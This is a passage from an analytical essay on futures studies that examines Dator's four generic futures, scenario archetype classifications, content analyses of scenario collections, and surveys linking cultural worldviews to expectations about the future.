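Believers in transformation find all of this timid, because they expect robotics, artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and space settlement to change life completely. They see nature as something to redesign and expect the whole Earth to become artificial eventually. In this future, machines do the work, people are free for creativity and play in a world of "full unemployment", and some people are no longer human in the present sense. Technologists such as Ray Kurzweil are the typical advocates. In 1998 Dator also recognised a "high spirit" variety, in which new beliefs drive the change, but technology dominates his later accounts. He has admitted that his own preferred future is transformational. His former student Inayatullah (2013),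 in *Learnings From Futures Studies*, remembers him praising artificial intelligence and space travel in the 1970s, on a campus where people wanted a return to simplicity.

The same person can invoke different futures at different times. Dator lists the American politician Newt Gingrich under growth for *Winning the Future* and under discipline for *A Contract with Earth*, written with Terry Maple. Dator also lists the environmentalist James Speth under both collapse and discipline. An author may warn of collapse in one book so that readers will accept discipline in the next. An image of the future is therefore an unreliable guide to its author's whole worldview.

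### The workshop and Hawaii 2050

Dator uses the four futures mainly in workshops for organisations and communities that want to plan. The full process has seven steps:

1. Participants discuss the history of their community, from its beginning if possible.
2. They air their complaints about the present, and what they like about it.
3. They consider which trends and new issues could matter over the next 20 to 50 years.
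4. They "experience" at least one of the four futures.
5. They describe a future they would prefer.
6. They decide what to do now to move towards it.
7. They set up a permanent group to watch for changes and eventually repeat the process.

The fourth step needs at least 12 people, three for each future, and has no upper limit. Participants sit in groups of no more than ten. Each person receives a description of one future and does not see the others until the groups report back. Their instructions are to suspend disbelief and treat this future as their life: "Love it, because you can't leave it." They discuss what people do all day, which present problems have disappeared and which new ones have arisen. Then they judge how probable and how desirable the future is, and name five things to do now to bring about its good parts and five to prevent the bad ones. Dator advises against facilitators,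 who tend to take over. If most groups found a way to live successfully in their future, the organiser points this out at the end.

Dator treats such results as evidence that no future is a best or worst case. But participants are instructed to make the best of their situation and to dwell on its negative aspects only to find a positive response, so a group that follows the instructions will naturally report a successful life. The order of the questions may also matter, since participants imagine living in a future before they judge its probability.

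The most elaborate version took place in August 2006, at the opening of the Hawaii 2050 Sustainability Project. Jake Dunagan and Stuart Candy led a team that turned four large rooms at a convention centre into four versions of Hawaii, with objects, ambient sounds and "representatives from the future". The organisers divided more than 500 citizens into four groups and led each group into a room without any preparation. Each group spent 45 minutes there and another 45 in a different future. The groups then discussed the experience, and scribes recorded their answers to set questions for use in the next stages of the project.

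Over 500 people spent part of a day on this, which suggests that staging can at least hold the public's attention. Dator's account doesn't compare their beliefs before and afterwards, or with those of citizens who only read the scenarios. A comparison would have been quite easy to arrange, because different groups visited different rooms. The people in charge also had reasons to think well of the method. Candy wrote a dissertation on the design of such experiences, *The Futures of Everyday Life*, and thanks Dator in it for his mentorship.

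### Deductive forecasting, with a town library

The four futures describe whole societies. To apply them to something smaller, Dator uses what he calls deductive forecasting. The forecaster studies the subject's history and present state, assumes that society has followed one of the four futures, and works out what the subject would then be like. His example in the 1998 article is the family, which would differ under growth, collapse, discipline and transformation.

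Bengston, Dator and colleagues (2016) used the method for the US Forest Service in *Alternative Futures for Forest-Based Nanomaterials*. Two of the service's social scientists and two futurists from Hawaii worked on the project from September 2014 to July 2015. Before writing any scenarios about materials made from tiny wood particles, they studied why the service existed. Its founders in 1905 wanted a sustainable supply of timber and protection against floods. A forecaster can then test whether those aims still matter in each future, for example by asking whether anyone will still need timber.

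The library in the imaginary town of 40,000 is a simpler case. Suppose it opened a century ago to lend books to people who could not afford them, and now also offers children's story hours, computers and a warm place to sit.

Under continued growth, the town reaches 52,000 inhabitants and taxes pay for a second branch on the northern estates. The council expects an economic return, so the library runs courses for job seekers and rents desks to new businesses. Its old building in the centre has become valuable, and every few years somebody proposes selling it.

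After a collapse, the council can no longer pay the librarians. Volunteers open the building three days a week if there is fuel for the generator. Residents who used to look things up online come in for printed manuals on repairing pumps and preserving food, and the library is more important to them than it has been for decades.

In a disciplined town, households have agreed to own less. The library lends drills, sewing machines and camping equipment as well as books, closes at dusk to save electricity, and keeps records of the river. A committee checks whether new books fit the town's values, and some residents resent this.

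In the transformation future, the library loses its original purpose because machines can answer any question and produce any book on request. People without jobs come for company, to make things, and to read works they know a human wrote. The librarian spends much of the day working out which works were written by humans.

The method is only loosely deductive. In a valid deduction, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are, but a growing economy could just as well close the library by making everyone rich enough to buy books. The forecaster supplies the causal links, as whoever wrote the town's two earlier stories did. The method does provide a set of very different starting points and a reason to ask what the library is for. A forecaster who knows little about libraries would probably produce stock images. FoAM's *Four Generic Futures*, a practitioners' guide, warns that without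 careful facilitation the four can become "unimaginative cliches".

### Do nearly all images fit?

Some of Dator's own examples are difficult to assign to one of his four futures. For students at the International Space University in Strasbourg, he wrote a scenario in which the United States dominates the world, restricts individual rights at home and emphasises common values derived from the Bible. He classed it as continued growth, although he defines discipline partly by its religious values. Another scenario for the same students describes self-sufficient communities that formed after a short dark age. It combines collapse with discipline, two futures that Dator calls mutually exclusive in his keynote.

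Dator's reading list also puts the 2004 edition of *The Limits to Growth* under discipline. *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons* (Hines, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) cites the 1972 edition for its finding that collapse was the most likely outcome. Either discipline or collapse is a defensible category for the book, because it warns of collapse and recommends restraint. A coding procedure would have to specify whether to classify a work by the future its author expects or the one its author wants.

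One problem with the four categories is that they describe different kinds of things. Growth and collapse are directions in which a society can move, discipline is a way of responding to limits, and transformation is a change in what society or humanity is. The categories can therefore overlap. For example, a country could impose discipline to keep growing.

The study by Hines and his colleagues gives a rough idea of how often scenarios don't fit such a scheme. They collected more than 100 old sets of scenarios and tried to match each scenario to one of four archetypes, modified from Dator's. They dropped a set if even one of its scenarios fitted poorly, which left 78, so more than a fifth of the sets contained at least one poor fit. That is a respectable result for a simple scheme, but it does not support the claim that all scenarios fit. A good fit would also prove little, because the categories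 are so broad that almost any story involves something growing, falling apart, holding back or changing completely. Stronger tests come from systematic coding of large scenario collections and from a survey of whether people's worldviews match the futures they expect.

### No best case, no worst case and equal odds

Dator claims that none of the four futures is a best or worst case. This is a sensible rule for running a workshop, because people disagree about what they want and some people benefit even from disasters, just as lawyers, doctors and police officers earn their living from other people's misfortunes. But it goes too far as a claim about value, because Dator's possible forms of collapse include human extinction, which would benefit no one.

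Dator makes a bolder claim about probability: "In the long run, all four generic forms have equal probabilities of happening". He gives no evidence for this, and its meaning is unclear. If he means that every society will eventually go through each future, as he believes history shows, all four probabilities could be close to 100 percent. If he means that a society is equally likely to be in any of the four at some distant date, each has a probability of 25 percent.

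If a forecaster gives each future a probability of 25 percent because there is no reason to favour any of them, the probabilities depend on how somebody drew up the list. Splitting transformation into its high-tech and high-spirit varieties gives five futures at 20 percent each, which raises transformation as a whole from 25 to 40 percent without any change in the world. There may also be reasons to favour some futures. In *Four images of the future*, an article adapted from a 2013 address, Dator argues that all thinking about the future must now take account of shifts in energy, the economy, the environment and government. If those shifts are as important as he believes, they presumably make some of the four futures more likely than others.

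The nearest thing to data comes from Hines and his colleagues, who took 25 sets of old scenarios that had reached their end date and judged what had actually happened in the field each set covered. In 3 cases the field was still in its original state, in 7 it had collapsed, in 9 it had adapted enough to survive (the category they use instead of discipline), and in 5 it had transformed. They placed the remaining case between collapse and adaptation. Leaving that one out, we would expect 6 cases in each group if the odds were equal. A standard chi-squared test shows that chance alone would then produce a spread at least this uneven about a third of the time. The figures are therefore compatible with equal odds, but with only 24 cases they are also compatible with very unequal ones. They also cover periods of only 10 to 16 years, which is too short to show what happens in the long run.

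The best reply to these objections is that Dator intends the set to widen people's thinking. In the 1998 article he says he aims to help students and clients examine their own image of the future by comparing it with other people's. Inayatullah similarly explains that the futurist's role is to challenge the official future and keep absurd or disturbing possibilities in view. For this purpose, the four futures only need to be very different from one another. They also have an advantage here over the two-by-two matrix. The town council's four stories could all assume that the national subsidy would continue, but a collapse scenario makes that assumption hard to keep.

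This reply justifies giving each future equal time in a workshop, but it does not make them equally probable. A council deciding how much to spend on flood defences still needs some idea of the odds. Whether the exercise widens thinking also has to be tested. Inayatullah is confident that training in alternative futures partly explains why Queensland's government coped much better with flooding than the authorities dealing with floods in Pakistan or with Hurricane Katrina. These places differ in wealth, administration and the kind of disaster they faced, so the comparison is very weak evidence. A better test would give some planning groups the four futures and others a different method, and count the possibilities each group considers.

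### The variants of Bezold and Hines

Some of Dator's colleagues and successors have adapted the four futures to suit their own work. Bezold and Dator were among the founders of the Institute for Alternative Futures, an American organisation that helps communities and public bodies plan. *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2010) describes its method. Participants write an "expectable" scenario, which is their best guess, then a challenging one about what could go wrong, and then one or two visionary ones in which they achieve what they hope for. Contrary to two of Dator's rules, the method names a most likely future and labels others by how good or bad they are. It suits groups that need to agree on a goal, but it may leave their idea of the most likely future unexamined.

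Bezold cites Alternatives for Washington, a 1970s public exercise in Washington state, as evidence that a shared vision can matter. More than 60,000 people took part, and participants generated 11 alternative futures and voted on them. Five years after it ended, the state budget office estimated that about 80 percent of the recommendations were in place, despite a hostile new governor, though some of those policies might have passed without the exercise.

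Andy Hines and his colleagues at the University of Houston apply the archetypes to a particular field, such as lodging or higher education, which they treat as a system with its own way of doing things. They turn growth into a "baseline" in which present trends continue. They replace discipline with "new equilibrium", in which a system under pressure makes compromises to preserve its essence, as governments did when they bailed out banks in the Great Recession. Collapse means dysfunction, which can be as mild as a recession. Transformation means new rules, which can come from technology, values or economics.

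| | Dator | Bezold | Hines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of future | Continued growth, collapse, discipline, transformation | Expectable, challenging, one or two visionary | Baseline, collapse, new equilibrium, transformation |
| Basis for sorting | Beliefs about how the world works | What people expect, fear and hope for | What happens to an existing system |
| Most likely future | None | The expectable one | Depends on how far ahead one looks |
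| A "conserver society" | Discipline | Visionary for people who want it | New equilibrium if the old economy survives, otherwise transformation |

The Houston team also proposes that a field starts in the baseline, then passes through collapse or new equilibrium, and may eventually transform. It judged that 26 of the 78 fields were still in the baseline, 45 had reached the middle stage and 7 had transformed. None had gone from a clear collapse to transformation, which counts against the popular idea that fundamental change requires a crisis. But most of the scenario sets had not reached their end dates, and the team acknowledges "a degree of subjectivity" in these judgements. One member usually assessed each set and a single author then reviewed them all for consistency, so there is no measure of agreement between independent judges. The team also knew which pattern it hoped to find. It classed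 Dator's own 1999 scenarios for Hawaii, which run to 2030, as baseline followed by collapse, though many people in Hawaii would probably disagree.

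## Counts of what large collections of scenarios contain

Content analysis sorts images of the future more systematically than Dator's method does. Researchers gather a large collection of texts, ask the same questions about each one and count the answers. Several teams have studied scenarios this way since 2012, and their counts give a fair idea of which futures scientists, planners and film-makers produce most often.

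### The Global Scenario Group's six types

Many researchers sort scenarios with a scheme from the Global Scenario Group, an international team that the Tellus Institute and the Stockholm Environment Institute assembled in 1995. The group proposed three kinds of world in 1997 and later divided each into two.

| World | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Market Forces | Free trade and deregulation drive growth, and people rely on markets to solve social and environmental problems |
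| Conventional | Policy Reform | Governments push hard for social and environmental goals, but consumers hardly change their habits |
| Great Transitions | New Sustainability Paradigm | People come to care more about solidarity and quality of life than consumption, and build global institutions |
| Great Transitions | Eco-Communalism | Self-reliant local communities govern themselves and trade little |
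| Barbarization | Fortress World | Elites in protected enclaves control vital resources, with a poor majority outside |
| Barbarization | Breakdown | Conflict spreads until institutions and markets disintegrate |

Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012), in *Scenario Archetypes*, examined how widely the scheme applies. For a British urban regeneration project, they wanted to know whether they could use existing scenarios instead of writing new ones. They identified more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011, and placed some of them under the six types by comparing their storylines and core values. They placed more than 160 according to the paper's abstract, but more than 150 according to its conclusion. They concluded that scenarios which look very different mostly converge on the group's types.

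This agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Hunt and colleagues do not report how many of the other 290 or so scenarios they tried and failed to place, so nobody can work out a success rate. Some of the scenarios they did place were derived from the scheme itself, so it is no surprise that they match. The African Environment Outlook built its scenarios from four of the group's types, and members of the group helped to write those in the United Nations' Global Environment Outlook. The types also overlap, with the climate scenario B1 appearing under both Policy Reform and New Sustainability Paradigm, and A2 under both Fortress World and Breakdown.

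Only three scenarios fitted Breakdown. Hunt and colleagues suggest that this is because people least like to consider such a world possible, and because planners find it hard to test anything in a society already too far gone. The Global Scenario Group wrote a story for Breakdown but never quantified it. It did not quantify Eco-Communalism either. Paul Raskin, the president of the Tellus Institute, explained that the group did not want to emphasise a future it found implausible when countries were becoming so interdependent. Writers' views of what is plausible or useful therefore limit what readers get to judge.

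Hunt and colleagues suspect that the other four types have been popular because "people can imagine living there", perhaps having seen something similar in another country or even the next street. This explanation would fit the theories of why stories convince, but Hunt and colleagues did not test it on an audience.

### Categories from software and from films

Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, used software to analyse documents about the future. They extracted material for each of Dator's four futures and then turned it into full scenarios themselves. In a case study on the future of work, they report that this saved a lot of time without making the scenarios worse. But the analysis cannot show whether four is the right number, because they specified Dator's types in advance. To test that, they would need software to group the documents without those types,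 to see whether similar ones emerged.

Fergnani came closer to such a test in a project with Zhaoli Song. Fergnani and Song (2020), in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, observe that nobody had rigorously tested whether Dator's four futures capture the variety of human imagination. They analysed 140 science fiction films using grounded theory, a procedure in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed set. Fergnani and Song (2020), in *The six scenario archetypes framework*, report six archetypes. Cherryflava's *Science fiction can help us explore the future better*, a blog post, reproduces their definitions with examples:

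- Growth & Decay: corporations take over much of the work of government, and technology advances while society decays (*Ready Player One*).
- Threats & New Hopes: life is much as it is now, but a catastrophe threatens humanity and governments unite to prevent it (*Transcendence*).
- Wasteworlds: the catastrophe has already happened, and the survivors often live in scattered tribes (*Mad Max: Fury Road*).
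- The Powers That Be: after a catastrophe, a dictatorship controls technology and restricts freedom, supposedly to prevent another (*Aeon Flux*).
- Disarray: crime, war, poverty or infertility plagues an otherwise familiar world (*Children of Men*).
- Inversion: aliens or some other superior being dominate humans (*A Quiet Place*).

Some of these resemble Dator's futures. Wasteworlds is a form of collapse, and The Powers That Be is a harsh version of discipline. Growth & Decay combines growth with elements of collapse, which also suggests that Dator's categories overlap. But the study does not establish that there are six types of future, because the number depends partly on how finely the analysts divide their material. Lee (2021), in *Beyond archetypes*, objects that Growth & Decay groups *Her*, *Blade Runner* and *Avatar* in a category too broad to explain what is distinctive about each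 film.

Lee also says that five of the six archetypes involve catastrophic change. That count is generous, since only three of the definitions mention an actual or impending catastrophe, but all six contain disaster, decay, disorder or subjugation. Films need conflict, so the archetypes probably reflect what makes a good film more than the whole range of human imagination.

### How scenarios of the global environment treat the present order

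Collapse is much rarer in scientific scenarios than in films. In *Between continuous presents and disruptive futures*, Lauer, de Castro and Carpintero (2024) set out to measure continuity bias in scientific scenarios, which is the tendency to leave present economic, political and cultural arrangements unchanged. Raskin and others had already complained about this bias, but Lauer and colleagues knew of no systematic count of it.

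They searched Google Scholar for works in English, published between January 2000 and January 2024, that contained a story about society and the environment worldwide until at least 2050. From 2,813 results and some follow-up searches, they kept 243 works containing 993 scenarios. Many of these were copies or slight variations of others, leaving 342 distinct scenarios. The team scored each on three scales:

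- Economy, from −11 (highly post-capitalist) to +11 (highly capitalist), covers eleven features, such as profit, private property, wage labour and inequality.
- Governance, from −8 to +8, covers eight features, such as whether states or other bodies control security, migration, money and trade.
- View of nature, from −5 to +5, covers five features, such as whether people value nature for itself or only for its uses.

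Positive numbers correspond to the arrangements that Lauer and colleagues consider dominant today. The present world scores +11, +5 and +3.

Of the 342 distinct scenarios, 294 (86 percent) had positive scores on all three scales, and 83 of these matched the present exactly. Another 37 broke with present arrangements on one scale, meaning they scored zero or below on it. Five did so on two scales and five on all three. The remaining scenario, the Inversion archetype from the film study, scored zero on every scale, but the team treated it as an outlier because humans no longer run the planet in it.

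The scenarios that broke on all three scales have names like *Innovative Commons* and *Post-Growth World*. They describe common property, local currencies and forms of government ranging from self-sufficient communities to global confederations. At least four of the 48 scenarios outside the majority are archetypes from the film study, so the scientific literature contributed even fewer alternatives of its own than that count.

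Researchers also use the conventional scenarios far more often. Two families of climate scenarios account directly for 588 of the 993, or 59 percent. These are the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) and an older set of four known as A1, A2, B1 and B2. All nine keep present arrangements on all three scales. The table compares the SSPs with two scenarios from the Global Scenario Group.

| Scenario | Appearances | Economy | Governance | View of nature |
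|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present world | – | +11 | +5 | +3 |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | 130 | +11 | +5 | +3 |
| SSP1, Sustainability | 116 | +7 | +3 | +2 |
| SSP5, Fossil-fueled Development | 90 | +11 | +4 | +5 |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | 86 | +10 | +8 | +4 |
| SSP4, Inequality | 73 | +11 | +3 | +4 |
| Policy Reform | 5 | +4 | −3 | +3 |
| Great Transition | 5 | +1 | −6 | 0 |

Researchers use the scenarios of rivalry and inequality least, so Lauer and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer desirable futures. They may be right, but the rivalry scenario appears only four fewer times than the one of fossil-fuelled development, which researchers may choose to study severe warming rather than because they like it.

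About 65 percent of the distinct scenarios had been quantified with computer models. On average, these scored +9.7 on economy, +4.4 on governance and +2.8 on nature, compared with +8.2, +2.4 and +2.2 for purely verbal scenarios. The verbal scenarios mostly stayed close to the present too, but the quantified ones were closer on every scale, especially governance. Perhaps modellers find it easier to calculate a world that resembles the one their data came from. They may also write less about property or migration when a model does not need it, and the scoring method would then make their scenarios look more conventional. The averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

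### Scoring the Great Transition

To score the Great Transition scenario, for instance, the coder looked in the text for evidence on each feature. A feature typical of the present order scored +1, its opposite scored −1, and a mixture of both scored 0. In scenarios generally, strictly closed borders would score +1 for state control of migration, and a universal basic income would score −1 for dependence on wages.

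Great Transition's economic total was +1, which would mean six capitalist features and five non-capitalist ones if none was mixed. On the same assumption, its governance total of −6 would mean one feature on the side of the state system and seven against it. Its total of zero for nature could come from two features on each side and one mixed feature. The scenario thus broke with present arrangements on governance and nature but stayed in the capitalist half of the economic scale by one point.

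That point could have come from a feature the scenario never mentioned. When a text contained no information about a feature, Lauer and colleagues gave the feature its present-day value. The present economy scores the full +11, so each economic feature that a scenario leaves out adds a point to the capitalist side. A scenario could explicitly replace competition, profit, private property, wage labour and markets, leave out the other six features, and still score 6 − 5 = +1, which would classify it as capitalist and surprise most readers.

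Under this rule, unstated features determined about 72 percent of the final positions across all the scenarios, and explicit statements determined 28 percent. Only 51 scenarios contained any information about property, so the default supplied the property score for the other 291.

Leaving unstated features out of the total would create a different problem, because a scenario that mentioned only a shrinking economy would score −1 and count as post-capitalist, even if its authors had never thought of changing anything else. The default is also a reasonable guess about what readers will assume, though it is a less reliable guide to what the authors believed. Unless told otherwise, readers will probably assume that people in 2050 still own their homes.

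### One coder, and the authors' reply

The first author, Arthur Lauer, coded every scenario. He followed a codebook, discussed difficult cases with his colleagues, and reviewed the scores halfway through and again at the end. These steps should make the coding more consistent, but they don't show whether another coder would have reached the same scores. For instance, Lauer gave Policy Reform −3 on governance, meaning a clear break with the state system, while Hunt and colleagues describe the same scenario as a future "without major changes in the state-centric international order". The two teams may have used different versions of the story, but the disagreement is a good reason to use a second coder.

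Lauer and colleagues acknowledge that the default rule could overestimate continuity bias, because critics of the present order may not discuss every feature. They reply that their interest is in systematic departures from the present, which do not depend on one or two features. They also found that scenarios that departed from the present in one respect tended to do so in others. Their main findings held in sensitivity analyses that did not assume every feature counts equally.

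The reply is persuasive about small errors. If Great Transition moved across the line, six scenarios instead of five would break with the present order on all three scales, which hardly matters beside 294. But changing the weights does not test the default rule or the coder's judgment. It would help to know how much of the 28 percent of explicit information supports the present order and how much breaks with it.

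The default matters much less for economic growth, because 241 of the 342 scenarios mention whether the economy grows or shrinks. Lauer and colleagues classify 32 scenarios as post-growth. Even if all 32 are among the 241, the other 209, or about 87 percent, are not post-growth. The tendency towards continuity on this feature therefore does not come mainly from the scoring rule.

The count by Lauer and colleagues measures how often scenarios keep present arrangements, not whether they are wrong to do so. States and markets may well still dominate the world in 2050, and scenarios that assume this would then be right. Lauer and colleagues doubt it, arguing that growth cannot continue indefinitely on a finite planet and that competing states have little reason to accept the strict environmental agreements many scenarios rely on. But they concede that fast, deep change in all three areas appears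 less plausible, because social systems have so much inertia.

The lack of explicit information is harder to defend. Only 53 scenarios indicate whether the economy exists mainly to make profits or meet needs, and only six mention women. Readers can easily miss assumptions like these, as with the subsidy in the town council's four stories.

Many of the more radical scenarios also leave out the transition. Of those that break with present arrangements, 26 describe a future in which the change has already happened, while 23 give some account of how it comes about. (These add up to 49 rather than 48, a small inconsistency in the paper.) A missing transition may make an unusual future harder to believe for readers who check a story one step at a time.

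### The people who design scenarios

A collection may also reflect who took part in writing its scenarios. Harmáčková, Eisenack and colleagues (2025), in *Value archetypes in future scenarios*, examined this using 257 scenarios from peer-reviewed studies. The scenarios came from a review for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, and most were local or national. The coders first coded training scenarios independently, then compared and discussed their results, repeating this until their approach was consistent.

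The researchers recorded which of ten values each scenario contained. Some concerned what people value, such as nature itself, material goods like food, or services like clean air. Others concerned who or what benefits, and why nature matters. People valued nature as a means to some human end in 97 percent of the scenarios, but for its own sake in only 25 percent.

An algorithm then searched for the five combinations of three values that together covered the most scenarios. A scenario could belong to more than one combination, and the five covered all but 14 of the 257:

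- Individualist: nature supplies material benefits to individuals.
- Conservationist: nature benefits individuals by regulating things like water and climate.
- Planned conservation: people use both material and regulating benefits.
- Fixing for society: the regulating benefits go to society as a whole.
- Pristine ideals: people value nature for itself and for its benefits to society.

Harmáčková and colleagues used a measure called lift to connect these with the designers. Suppose experts helped to design 32 percent of all scenarios but 40 percent of the Individualist ones. The lift would be 40/32 = 1.25, meaning experts and Individualist values occur together 25 percent more often than if they were unrelated. A lift below 1 means they occur together less often than if they were unrelated.

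Experts and academics helped design Pristine ideals scenarios less often than expected, while governments and communities did so more often. Experts appeared more often than expected in the other four groups. This suggests that a wider range of participants could bring less common values into scenarios, but it does not show that the participants caused the difference. Pristine ideals were also more common in local scenarios, and local projects may be more likely both to invite residents and to focus on protecting a particular place. "Experts and academics" is also a very broad category, because published studies rarely describe the participants in detail.

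Harmáčková and colleagues distinguish the values in a scenario from those of its designers. The same group usually writes a whole set of scenarios, and might describe a greedy society in one and a generous society in another. Nobody measured the designers' own values. Because scenarios in a set share designers, the 257 scenarios provide fewer than 257 independent pieces of evidence.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about broad scenario types. Researchers usually divide sustainable futures into two groups, regional and global, but Harmáčková and colleagues found four combinations of values among them. People might protect a forest in one sustainable scenario because it cleans their air, and in another because they think the forest matters in itself. Readers with different worldviews might respond quite differently to these two scenarios.

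### What audiences are offered and what they believe

A count of scenarios shows which stories people can easily find, but not which ones they read or believe. The 130 appearances of SSP2 are in academic works, which most people never read. Far more people have probably seen *Mad Max*, but viewers can enjoy a film about a ruined civilisation without expecting civilisation to collapse.

*Instant Futures* analyses 88 stories that students wrote about undesirable futures, which brings it a little closer to the audience. The researchers sorted the stories by familiar science fiction motifs, such as a dead world without nature, and included a category for stories with no visible motif. The students borrowed common combinations of ideas from popular fiction but did not closely copy particular works. This suggests that people draw on widely available stories when they make up their own. The sample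 cannot show how common pessimism is, because it contains only stories about undesirable futures, and the students did not necessarily expect the futures they described.

The same caution applies to the 86 percent of environmental scenarios that keep present arrangements. Their readers may expect capitalism and the state system to last, or may consider those scenarios naive, and researchers can find out only by asking them.

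## Surveys linking people's worldviews to the futures they expect

If people's worldviews influence what they expect, people who think alike about society should fear similar disasters, as cultural theory predicts. The anthropologist Mary Douglas laid the theory's foundations in 1970 and later developed it with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky to explain why people in the same society disagree about which dangers are serious.

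### Four outlooks and four ideas of nature

Douglas compared ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how firmly people belong to a bounded community, and "grid" is how much fixed roles and rules determine what each person may do. Combining the two gives four outlooks, each with its own belief about nature. People with different outlooks would respond differently to the imaginary town's river, which runs low every August.

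| Outlook | Group | Grid | Belief about nature | Likely response to the failing river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Strong | Strong | Stable within limits that experts can identify | Have engineers set a limit, and enforce it |
| Individualistic | Weak | Weak | Robust, and able to recover from most damage | Let somebody find a cheaper source and sell the water |
| Egalitarian | Strong | Weak | Fragile, and easily pushed into collapse | Stop building and share what there is |
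| Fatalistic | Weak | Strong | Unpredictable, and beyond anyone's control | Wait and see whether it rains |

According to the theory, people adopt the belief about nature that supports their way of life. Egalitarians see nature as fragile because that gives society a reason to restrain anyone who gets rich by damaging it, while individualists believe it recovers by itself, which leaves little need for regulation. *Are climate change perceptions related with plastic policy support?* cites research consistent with the theory, in which people with individualistic values tended to doubt the risk of global warming and people with egalitarian values tended to accept it.

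### Five myths of the future

Boschetti, Price and Walker (2016), in *Myths of the future and scenario archetypes*, extended this approach from present risks to the future as a whole. In an online survey in June 2014, they asked 950 Australians to rate the likelihood of 94 statements on a seven-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The midpoint was "possible", which is awkward because people can think something is possible but very unlikely. The statements, listed in Boschetti and Price's *Myths of the Future Questionnaire*, cover the environment, technology, the economy, society and politics, and range from rising crime to mining the moon.

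The 94 statements form 4,371 pairs, which is too many correlations to interpret one at a time. Factor analysis summarises them by identifying groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together across respondents. Suppose people who expect more crime also tend to expect law and order to decline, but are no more or less likely than others to expect species to die out. The statements about crime and about law and order then probably reflect one underlying factor, and the statement about species reflects another. Researchers can give each respondent a score on each factor.

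The analysis found seven clusters of statements, five of which held up. Boschetti and colleagues call these five "myths of the future", using "myth" to mean a widely shared story rather than a false one. Judging by their names and the questionnaire statements, the myths correspond roughly to the archetypes of Dator and the Global Scenario Group as follows.

| Myth | Closest of Dator's futures | Closest Global Scenario Group type |
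|---|---|---|
| Social crisis | Collapse | Breakdown |
| Eco-crisis | Collapse | Breakdown |
| Techno-optimism | Continued growth, or high-tech transformation | Market Forces |
| Power and economic inequality | No close match | Fortress World |
| Social transformation | Discipline, or high-spirit transformation | New Sustainability Paradigm |

The match is loose partly because factor analysis groups statements, not people. The same respondent can expect both wonderful medicine and growing inequality, and score high on both myths. The five myths therefore do not divide Australians into five groups, and each myth is more like part of a scenario than a complete one. The survey cannot confirm or refute Dator's claim that nearly all images of the future fit his four types.

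### Two kinds of decline

People who expect decline differ in the kind of decline they expect. Respondents who favoured hierarchy were more inclined to expect social order to break down, while those who favoured equality were more inclined to expect ecological disaster. A hierarchical worldview had a correlation of 0.24 with scores for social crisis and −0.28 with scores for eco-crisis, on a scale from −1 to +1 where zero means no linear relationship. Cultural theory would predict this pattern, because each group expects the disaster that its worldview leads it to fear.

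Researchers who asked only whether things would get worse could miss this. If they standardised the two crisis scores and added them into a single measure of pessimism, the correlations with hierarchy would almost cancel out, leaving one between −0.02 and −0.03, assuming the two scores are not negatively related to each other. The researchers would conclude that worldview is unrelated to expecting decline.

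The distinction also matters when writing a collapse scenario. If the town collapses because its river fails, egalitarian readers may recognise the future they fear, while hierarchical readers may find it far-fetched. These reactions could be reversed if the town collapses because nobody respects the police. Dator puts both scenarios in the single category of collapse, which gives a writer no reason to notice the choice between them.

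Some of the correlation with social crisis may come from asking similar questions twice. The questionnaire's predictions include the decline of traditional morals and family values, and its worldview statements include a complaint that society has become "too soft and feminine". People who agree with the complaint are already close to accepting the prediction. The result for eco-crisis is better evidence for cultural theory, because the questionnaire's seven statements about equality do not mention nature.

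### How much a correlation of 0.24 explains

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance (how much people's scores differ) in one measure that the other accounts for. Since 0.24² = 0.058, differences in hierarchical worldview account for about 6 percent of the variance in expectations of social crisis, and about 8 percent for eco-crisis. The rest must come from other influences, such as age, personal experience and careless answers. Chance is unlikely to explain the 0.24 correlation itself, since the 95 percent confidence interval for a random sample of 950 runs from about 0.18 to 0.30.

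A factor that explains 6 percent of the variance can still matter more than that figure suggests. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. If we leave out independents and assume equal numbers in each party, the gap corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, so party also explains about 6 percent of the variance. Few politicians would ignore a gap of 24 points, but anyone who guessed a person's answer from their party would be wrong about 47 percent of the Democrats and 29 percent of the Republicans. Similarly, groups with different worldviews can clearly differ in what they expect, even when a person's worldview is a poor guide to what that person expects.

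### Techno-optimism and satisfaction with the present

Respondents who scored high on techno-optimism saw little need for change. The questionnaire asked how much politics, society, the economy and other areas should change, with answers from "no change at all" to "an entirely different system is needed". People who expect new technology to supply clean energy and enough food under the present system may see little reason to replace it. The causation could also run the other way, since people who like present arrangements have a motive to believe in technical solutions, which let them take environmental problems seriously without giving anything up. The questions on techno-optimism and change may again overlap, since one of the predictions is that environmental problems will be fixed "without changing society".

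This combination of beliefs resembles the scenarios that Lauer and colleagues often found, in which present institutions survive. Such scenarios may appeal to techno-optimists, but Boschetti and colleagues asked people about separate statements, not whether they found whole scenarios credible. Their survey therefore does not directly test the hypothesis in *Behind the Scenarios* that decision makers believe only scenarios that match their worldview.

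However, the future people want can differ from the one they expect. In a later Australian survey, Chambers (2019) presented four scenarios for 2050 to a representative sample of 2,083 adults and to 492 volunteers. In the representative sample, 73 percent ranked the Community Well-being scenario first or second by preference, compared with the 50 percent expected from random ranking. Yet respondents ranked it the least likely of the four. Free Enterprise was considered the most likely scenario by 50 percent of the volunteers but only 32 percent of the representative sample, not far above the 25 percent expected from random choice. A survey of volunteers alone would have greatly exaggerated how many Australians expected this future.

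### Other countries and later dates

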